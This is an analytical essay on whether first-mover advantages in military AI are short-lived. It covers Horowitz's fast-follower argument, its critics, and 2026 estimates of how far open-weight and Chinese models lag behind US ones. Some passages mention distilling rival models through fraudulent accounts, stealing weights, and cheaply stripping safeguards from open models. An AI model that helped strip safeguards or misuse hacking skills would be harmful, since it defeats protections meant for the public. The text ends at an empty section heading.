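# Limited first-mover advantage in military AI: the fast-follower argument

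## Horowitz's argument that leads in military AI are short

The fast-follower argument holds that a country that gains a military advantage from commercial artificial intelligence will not keep it for long, because rivals can copy commercial technology quickly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made this argument in 2018. He has since served in the Pentagon as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, as the Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics* notes. If he is right, talk of an "AI race" overstates the value of being first and understates the value of using the technology well.

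Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) begins with Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark about AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) reports that Putin was giving a science lesson to open the Russian school year, and that he added that nobody should win a monopoly and that Russia would share its know-how if it led. Even this softer version assumes that a leader could keep its advantage, since an offer to share would mean little if others were about to get the same know-how anyway. A similar assumption underlies other statements that Horowitz collected, including China's 2017 national strategy, which referred to building a first-mover advantage, and a comparison of AI with the space race.

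### First movers, followers and diffusion

The term "first-mover advantage" comes from the study of business. Horowitz cites papers by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, and Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* defines it as the benefit a firm enjoys from entering a new market early. Between states, it is the benefit a state gains, and keeps for a time, by adopting a capability before its rivals. A fast follower matches the capability soon after the leader shows it. Followers have some advantages too, because they can free-ride on the pioneer's research and wait until other people's expensive experiments have shown which design works.

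According to Lieberman, a pioneer's lead can last only if at least one of four conditions holds. The pioneer can keep its technology proprietary, it can acquire scarce resources before anyone else, its customers face high switching costs, or it benefits from network effects, which draw people to a standard that others already use. Switching costs and network effects matter little between hostile armed forces, which are not competing for the same customers. Horowitz's argument about AI largely concerns the other two conditions, namely whether a military can keep its algorithms to itself and whether computing power is scarce enough to shut others out. Lieberman doubts that either gives much protection in business, because technological leads are hard to hold where progress is rapid and acquiring resources early seldom brings a large advantage.

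Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice from those who first have it to others. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the combustion engine, has uses across most of the economy, though economists usually require more than that. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021), a study of how such technologies change armed forces, lists three features from the economic literature: great room for continual improvement, a wide variety and range of uses, and strong complementarities with other technologies. Complementarity means that the large gains come only as other things change around the new technology. For instance, factories saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained a lot once they gave each machine its own motor.

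### Adoption capacity theory

Before he turned to AI, Horowitz developed a general theory of how military innovations spread, which he called adoption capacity theory. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argued that the money and organisational change a major military innovation requires govern how fast it spreads and who gains from it. He used "major military innovation" to mean a change in how leading armed forces fight, whether or not it involves a new device.

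The money a military needs to adopt an innovation depends mainly on the cost per unit. It also depends on whether the innovation has civilian uses, which Horowitz holds reduce the capital required, as a critical *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies explains. He expects a force to reorganise more easily if it defines its task broadly, spends money on experiments and is young, or has recently been shaken up by losing a war. Costly innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power because only rich states can buy them, while cheap ones threaten it. Innovations that require major reorganisation give the first mover a longer lead.

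Horowitz's cases include nuclear weapons, which are expensive but require little organisational change, and suicide terrorism, which costs little but requires much more organisational change. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz used these organisational demands to explain why al-Qaeda adopted suicide terrorism while older, established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

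The *Book Review* reasonably objects that Horowitz never quite defines organisational capital. This risks circular reasoning, in which we infer that a state had the capacity to adopt a technology from the fact that it did. The objection applies less to the financial side, which most of the fast-follower argument depends on, because analysts can check prices and civilian markets before anyone adopts the technology.

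Under Horowitz's theory, the factors that matter for AI are what a system costs, whether it grew out of commercial or military research, and how much a force must reorganise to use it. The need to reorganise is why the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier, fell behind in using it. Horowitz warned that the theory fits AI imperfectly because it deals with mature military innovations, and in 2018 he thought nobody had yet used AI in a way that counted as one.

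### Railways and stealth aircraft

Horowitz's argument depends most on whether a technology has commercial or military origins, a difference he illustrates with railways and stealth technology. Railways were of great military importance in the nineteenth century because they let armies mass and move troops faster than ever before. But merchants also wanted to ship goods quickly, and their demand helped to build dense networks around the world, so no country could keep a railway advantage for long. Stealth technology, which hides aircraft from radar, has only military uses. It is also expensive and complicated, and few states have managed to copy it.

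Commercial technology spreads faster than military technology partly because it attracts more people and investment. The companies that own it may sell it abroad, and foreign companies have a profit motive to copy it. Their governments can then turn to those companies for the technology. Commercial research is also less secret. Horowitz points to Google, which released its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and to researchers who publish their work on safety so that others will use it. Military research has fewer interested parties and tighter secrecy, so a rival must steal the technology or work it out from what it can observe.

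Stealth contrasts more starkly with AI than most military technologies do. Horowitz calls it an outlier, harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. An AI system from a defence laboratory might therefore take longer to copy than a commercial one and still spread much faster than stealth did.

### The argument step by step

Set out as a chain, the reasoning is this:

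1. AI is an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon.
2. Commercial demand drives its development.
3. Technologies that commercial demand drives spread fast.
4. Many military uses of AI rest on this commercially driven technology.
5. So leads in those uses are short.

Horowitz supports the first step by describing how many jobs AI can do in a military, such as steering vehicles, interpreting images and helping commanders to plan. He supports the second with figures in *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018), citing an estimate that private companies in North America invested $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes that year.

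The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which Horowitz supports mainly with examples. The best is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video automatically, because picking out objects in drone footage is much the same task for an algorithm as tagging holiday photographs. Drone swarms support the step less well. Companies and universities already had swarming algorithms in 2018, but a swarm in combat must reorganise itself in real time when the enemy shoots down some of its drones, a problem commercial users would not necessarily face.

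Ding and Dafoe accept that AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology and that civilians drive the development of such technologies. They dispute the third step, at least for armed forces. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, and armed forces also took decades to electrify. Russia pioneered jamming enemy radio in combat in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electrification as Britain did. On this view, a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, and laggards may never catch up.

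Part of the disagreement is over what counts as diffusion. Ding and Dafoe don't count the purchase of a single dynamo, and Horowitz would probably agree, since he repeatedly distinguishes owning a technology from using it well. An algorithm could pass from one country to another in months while the armed forces that receive it take decades to change. They still disagree about who does well during those decades. Horowitz expects many countries to be able to compete because of the technology's commercial origins, while Ding and Dafoe expect only those with the necessary industrial base to do so.

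### Two scenarios, and the price of computing

The argument's conclusion applies only to military uses that rely on commercial AI, and in 2018 Horowitz did not claim to know how many military uses would do so. His 2018 article is conditional throughout, and he considers two possible scenarios in turn.

If AI is dual-use, with military algorithms closely related to civilian ones, companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. The gap in military capability would then narrow between the United States and China and among other countries. Horowitz thought that competition would look less like the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes, and more like the competition over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century. If everyone's systems were of roughly equal quality, states might go back to competing on numbers,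 and they would also compete on how well they designed their forces, training and plans around the technology.

Militarily exclusive AI comes from research with no close civilian counterpart. Horowitz's main example is battle management, which means algorithms that coordinate a whole military operation at machine speed, perhaps with a human commander supervising. The closest commercial equivalent he could think of was a system that ran an entire factory. Such algorithms might need conceptual breakthroughs that rivals could not easily reproduce, and they would have to work alongside components that are classified or not for sale. Even image recognition, which has a civilian counterpart, needs extra protection against hacking and deception before a military can rely on it.

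If the most important uses turned out to be of this kind, first movers could keep substantial advantages. Even then, Horowitz did not expect the current leader to be safe. He expected the contest to stay among the leading militaries, such as the United States, China and Russia. One of them might overtake another, but he did not expect militaries outside the group to catch up generally. A Chinese military that developed battle management sooner, or was more willing to use it, might shift the balance in the Asia-Pacific.

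The cost of compute, meaning the hardware and time needed to train or run an AI model, helps determine how long a lead in military AI lasts. Horowitz uses the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A Reaper that flew itself would look the same from the outside but run different software, which is easy to copy. Training the algorithm in the first place takes a lot of hardware, though, and running it takes much less. Compute is therefore a large part of what adoption capacity theory calls unit cost. If compute keeps getting cheaper, more countries can train their own equivalents and leads shrink. If it stays too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread only where states trade it, agree to share it or steal it, and innovators will stay ahead for longer.

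A commercial origin is not enough by itself to make a lead short. An algorithm with many civilian uses would still concentrate power if only a few companies could afford to train it. The fast-follower argument would then fail for that algorithm, even if the claims about railways are correct.

### The firmer claim of 2020

Horowitz (2020) was more confident, writing in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that AI's general-purpose character will limit first-mover advantages in most areas of application, especially where the balance of power is concerned. In 2018 he had described two possible worlds, but he now distinguished two kinds of application. Countries with substantial militaries and information economies should be able to copy uses derived from commercial algorithms fairly quickly. Specialised uses would be less common but have much larger first-mover advantages, and his example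 was again an algorithm that helps commanders manage a complex battlespace.

Some of his reasons were new. He expected universities around the world to ease the shortage of AI programmers. He also argued that knowing a rival has built an algorithm for some task helps others build one, even if they don't know how the rival did it. He allowed that this might happen with battle management too. He now judged that the relative cost of computing power was falling.

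The support he cites for that last judgement is a little odd. One source is a study of algorithmic efficiency, which affects how much computing a given result requires. The other is an *Economist* article titled "The cost of training machines is becoming a problem". The two are compatible if existing results get cheaper to repeat while the newest ones get more expensive. That would help followers, but the leader would still have each new result to itself for a while.

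A more serious difficulty with "most" is that the number of uses is not a measure of their importance. Horowitz may well be right that most military uses will be of the commercial kind; he expects most of them to be in logistics, personnel and other work far from the fighting. But he also says that the rarer, specialised uses could have important consequences for the balance of power. A state could lose its lead in nine applications out of ten within a year and still hold a decisive lead in the tenth.

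Both texts also cover only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Horowitz chose this limit in 2018 because he thought narrow systems were the most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades. He largely set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks. Today's large language models write code, summarise reports and interpret images, so they are plainly not narrow in his sense, but they are not AGI either. Horowitz has applied the general-purpose label to newer AI as well, telling Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that AI is "not a specific widget". The label fits these models better than it fitted AlphaGo, but neither text addresses whether rivals can copy them as quickly as narrow systems.

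## How fast AI capabilities pass from leaders to followers

The fast-follower argument depends on commercial AI spreading quickly, and several groups now measure its speed. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that an American company had first offered the public an equally good model only 64 days earlier. That is very little time to turn a technical lead into a military one. But most other estimates are two to four times as long, and nearly all of them exclude American laboratories' unreleased models.

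### How to measure a lag

A model lag is the time between the leader's first reaching a level of AI capability and the follower's reaching it. To measure one, an analyst needs a common scale and two dates. Raschka used the Progress Index, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis scores old and new models alike. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model to score that much, meaning a model whose developer keeps the weights private, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The sum is then:

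- Leader reaches 337 with a public model: September 1, 2026
- Follower publishes weights that score 337: November 4, 2026
- Model lag: 64 days

The lag depends on how it is measured. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had offered the model through its own apps since October 23. So Moonshot itself was 52 days behind, and only people who needed the weights had to wait 64 days. The lag also grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3 it was 93 days, and the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368.

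### The estimates of 2026

Other testers use different scales. Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The UK AI Security Institute concentrates on hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers 70 short tasks and attacks on simulated networks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 applied Epoch's index to Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

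The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April with a method from exam design. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

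| Comparison | Source | Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Open-weight behind closed | Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed | UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch's index, average since January | 4 months |
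| Chinese behind US | scaling01 | July 2026 | Epoch's index, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Chinese behind US | CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| Chinese behind US | CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The two comparisons largely cover the same models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

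All of these lags are months long. Epoch AI's longer record also shows a lag of months, with Chinese models since 2023 trailing American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. The claim that commercial AI spreads fast therefore looks right for language models.

It is less clear that the lag is shrinking. The gap on hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. But Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how easily a trend line can mislead. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the line through past gaps projected a gap of zero on December 3, 2026, a forecast Dborin did not believe. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on the firm's other index that same day. Averaged over 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the gap had stayed just under five months throughout.

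### Why scores can flatter a follower

The estimated lag depends heavily on the test used. scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, while CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks it reported, whereas CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tests that developers could not have seen. On OTIS-AIME-2025, a public set of math problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or not, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are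 open models?*, compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and also found that open models were further behind on the private ones, by eight to ten months compared with four to six.

Some comparisons measure the gap in performance rather than in time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. Part of Stanford's evidence comes from people who vote for the better of two answers. In March, Stanford HAI (2026) listed Anthropic at 1,503 points and Alibaba at 1,449, which under the Elo formula used in chess means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. The scores are close, but voters who ask ordinary questions will seldom notice a difference that appears only on very hard ones.

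All the lags in the table are backward-looking: they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A leader who wants to know how long its present advantage will last needs what scaling01 calls the forward-looking lag, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the gap is g points, and the leader gains a points a year and the follower b, the backward-looking lag is g/a years and the forward-looking lag is g/b years. In July scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index and Moonshot about 14. At those rates, if Moonshot were five points behind Anthropic, the backward-looking lag would be about two and a half months and the forward-looking lag more than four months.

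### The channels

AI developers can get ideas, and sometimes code, from each other's published research. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and parts of the software it uses to run models and agents at scale (The Decoder, 2026). Leading American laboratories now disclose less. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing went into DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but lists no estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Leaders may therefore be learning as much from published research as followers are.

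Simply knowing that something can be done, which Horowitz mentioned in 2020, shows followers that their effort can succeed and roughly where to direct it, but they still have to do all the work. scaling01 gives this knowledge as one reason why catching up is easier than leading.

An open-weight release gives the recipient a complete working model to modify and run in private. This matters most to countries that could not train such a model themselves, since they need be no further behind the leader than the best open model is. The release does not give them the means to make the next model, however. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody can rebuild Kimi K3 from scratch, because Moonshot withheld the training data and published only its method of collecting the data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe.

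Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writes that major Chinese developers harvested outputs from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the practice helped.

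Distillation passes on only what the copier can get the original model to produce. Public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so there is little hacking output to collect. That may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse on hacking than on general benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

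Staff who change employers take with them practical knowledge that papers usually omit, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a huge training run stable. They leave the model weights and computers behind, so their knowledge is most useful to a company that already has its own hardware and data.

Stealing the weights would be far more valuable, because only theft could give a follower a finished model that its developer had never released. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would lack the people and data that produced it. Neither the thief nor the developer has much reason to announce a successful theft, so the published lags could not reflect it.

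Followers also rediscover advances independently, because laboratories everywhere use similar methods. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. The model's exceptional hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Any company that trains a model to code well enough may therefore get one that hacks well too. This seems to have happened to Z.ai in August with GLM-5.3, which it built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, a model two months older. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. A follower that rediscovers an advance gets everything it needs, but has to pay for all the development work itself.

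### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Military cyber units find and exploit flaws in software, so a model that can do this has military value without adaptation. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test of whether a commercial company can stop this skill from spreading.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its new Kimi model's training text and from the exercises used in later training. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported that the company did this because it did not want an open release to advance the frontier of hacking ability. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, released three months earlier, had solved 33.3%.

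The filtering removed 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, about a sixth. The rest presumably came with general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. That remaining skill became available on November 4 to every armed force with the hardware to run the model. Moonshot's restraint also did not keep the stronger skill out of circulation, since by its own count DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

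Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models at hacking. Scores on Moonshot's test are not comparable with Kimi K3's score on the Chrome flaws, and UK AISI tests models on simulated networks that have no defenders. Still, criminals already use open models against real targets. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model.

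Filtering has one advantage over training a model to refuse, which is that removing safeguards can't recover material the model never learned. A user who has the weights can often undo refusal training easily, and the committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model at a few thousand dollars in computing. A state with its own collection of exploits could still try to teach a filtered model the missing material.

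### What slows followers down

The computing needed to match an existing AI result falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150, though Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of the computing. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and if Moonshot, Kimi's developer, trained it on the outputs of American models, some of the saving relied on computing that other companies had already done.

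Staying close to the frontier costs more as models grow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open model, and scaling01 reports that several American laboratories are working on models of about ten trillion. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, though it treats the long-run gap as more a question of economics than of ability. Followers may not be able to buy this source of improvement with money alone.

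A country that has a model's weights also needs enough chips to run many copies. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, roughly the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model takes more. A single job can be cheap. UK AISI's attempts on a simulated corporate network cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6, and it estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a state that wanted to run a hundred thousand such agents at once would run short of chips long before it ran short of money. For this reason, scaling01 thinks model lags understate the American lead, because in a war it would matter whether a country had a million of the latest chips or a smaller number of older ones.

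American export controls target this weakness by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. It is hard to judge from the lags how well the controls work, because the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 shows that banned chips still reach Chinese companies, not that those companies can keep up without American hardware. Stricter enforcement might then lengthen the lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says export controls and a crackdown on distillation could produce a lag of up to nine months.

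China may soon slow diffusion too. In October 2026 it published draft export controls that, as Baptista reported, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The controls would mainly hurt third countries that rely on Chinese models. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro while the draft was still open for public comment, and published the model's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared. The effect of the controls will depend on whether officials count a general model with strong hacking skills as a restricted tool.

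### Models that laboratories withhold

Finally, a leader can slow the spread of capabilities by withholding a model, which also distorts measurements of that spread. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave only selected partners access, so they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Anthropic reported that in a test on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

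Followers could not download Mythos Preview or easily distil it, but its lead was still short. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's. Z.ai had taken five months to reach that level, and by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at detecting vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower on the Chrome flaws (54.4% against 78.0%).

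The measured length of a lead depends heavily on the starting date. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by February 24, and the public got a model of about the same general ability, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. A follower that reached this level in mid-September would be about three months behind by Raschka's method, which counts only public models. It would be five months behind the announcement of Mythos Preview and nearly seven months behind its first known internal use.

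Chinese companies also withhold models, though so far more briefly. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen interviewed an analyst who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay. As long as American laboratories hold back their best models for months and Chinese laboratories do so for weeks, comparing public models will understate the American lead by roughly the difference between the two delays.

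## From having a model to having military power

A military that gets an AI model as good as its rival's still has to turn it into something its forces can use. Even the country that had a technology first can fall behind at this stage, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier. Britain's HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, entered service in September 1918, and in 1921 a British mission went to Japan to help its navy learn to fly. By the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies used carriers better than the Royal Navy did. In November 1940 the Royal Navy attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto with 21 biplanes from a single carrier. The raid worked, but thirteen months later Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor.

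The Royal Navy had built its fleet around battleships and expected aircraft mainly to scout for them and correct their gunfire. It also lost control of its aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, which ran naval aviation from 1918 until the late 1930s. The US Navy set up its own Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of its carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so an officer could build a career on flying. Britain's choices had some justification, because it expected to fight in narrow European seas, within reach of land-based bombers, where carriers were less useful than in the Pacific.

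A leading military often has more to lose from change than its rivals, because its existing methods work and its senior officers won their rank by mastering them. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Ding and Dafoe recount that senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority on board.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes a similar case in US Army aviation, where Steckler served as an officer. In Iraq in 2006 the Army paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the brigade's commander said missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the two worked separately. But the Army went on treating drones as assistants to helicopters. From 2014 it paired the Apache with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took longer to launch and could not fly in weather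 the helicopter could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, yet the programme lasted until 2025. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Japan and the United States had little trouble getting aircraft carriers, which is encouraging for followers. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a leading weapon has since become much harder. They quote Horowitz as one of the scholars who assumed that copying was easy.

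In their account, an imitator has an advantage over an innovator only if it can acquire the necessary skills and facilities fairly easily and the innovator's know-how reaches it before the weapon is obsolete. Complexity makes both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two parts can interfere with each other, 300 parts form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that cause problems.

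Much of what they learn in doing so is tacit, meaning that they know it from experience and can't fully write it down. A spy who steals the drawings of a weapon doesn't gain that experience. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, after most of the staff who understood the process had retired or left. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to make the material again.

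Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. When Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still matched the ship within three to five years. Its civilian industry helped a great deal. Krupp's six-inch armour protected about as well as eight-inch plate from a British maker, and chemical companies supplied better propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies hit their targets at similar rates, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells.

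China began work on a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter in the late 1990s. China had far more foreign investment than Imperial Germany and stole American designs on a large scale. Gilli and Gilli judged that its J-20 was still inferior after twenty years of work. Engines were a particular weakness. Mauro Gilli told Gady of The Diplomat that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

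The comparison is well designed, because China had most of the advantages that should make copying easy. But two cases can't establish a trend across all weapons, and Horowitz had already called stealth an outlier in 2018. The assessment of the J-20 is also seven years old, so it is better evidence of how long copying took than of where China stands now. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal.

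Robert Farley, another critic, objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may be worth little in a contest between stealth aircraft and radar, since a couple of loose fasteners can give an aircraft away. They conceded that clever tactics and electronic warfare can partly make up for worse technology, as they did for Serbia in 1999. This concession matters to the fast-follower argument because a follower that can blunt the leader's advantage doesn't need to copy the leader's weapon.

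### Whether software escapes the objection

Model weights, unlike a stolen blueprint, contain everything the model learned in training, so a copy performs just like the original even if its new owner doesn't know how the developer made it. The complexity objection therefore largely fails for the model itself, and the lags of a few months between leading and following models are consistent with this.

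The objection applies again once the model has to work as part of a weapon. According to Gilli and Gilli, software was already the source of most delays and faults in advanced weapons. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 has 5.6 million, any of which may have to work correctly with a particular sensor or valve. The F-117 stealth aircraft could not taxi in a straight line without its flight-control software, which drew on more than twenty years of earlier work. *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), a short policy brief, extended the argument to AI. Gilli and Gilli doubted that AI would give countries without an established defence industry a cheap way round the problem, especially for ships and aircraft that must survive against a capable enemy.

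A military that copies a model also still needs its own data to use with it. An American official in charge of an Army AI programme said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, Steckler reports, and the US Navy keeps only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Hardware is another limit, because the best object-detection models that can run on small onboard processors perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. People must also trust the resulting system. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat.

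A follower needs little integration work to use a hacking model but a lot to use a system that picks targets. The Pentagon has already done most of that work through Project Maven, which it has developed since 2017. Steckler quotes an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets Maven's users could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. A rival with a copy of Claude but no equivalent of Maven would not get the same increase. Processing more targets also does not guarantee a better outcome. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, but Steckler finds that the strikes achieved little strategically.

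### The slow spread of electricity

Ding and Dafoe explain that armed forces were slow to electrify because electricity required so many changes in organisation and skills. Britain's fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900 but still had only a patchy global network in 1914. Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

Falling behind could have severe consequences. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. Russian forces also lacked the skill to encrypt their radio messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 Russians. The Russian military had tried hard to electrify by training scientists and encouraging domestic producers, but it relied on foreign transformers and measuring instruments, and the war cut off the supply.

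To check whether Russia was bad at all new technology, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which draw on a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which supports their view that broad technologies need a broad industrial base. But a comparison of two countries is only weak evidence, and Russia's submarines depended on German engines.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects will not arrive until around the 2050s. A few early successes like Maven are compatible with that pace. Armies had electric searchlights in the 1870s, but radar did not play a central part in war until the 1940s. In the meantime, Ding and Dafoe expect a large pool of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers. The United States and China both have such a pool, so Ding and Dafoe's objection weakens Horowitz's hope for smaller countries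 more than his doubt that the United States can keep a lead over China.

### American and Chinese adoption

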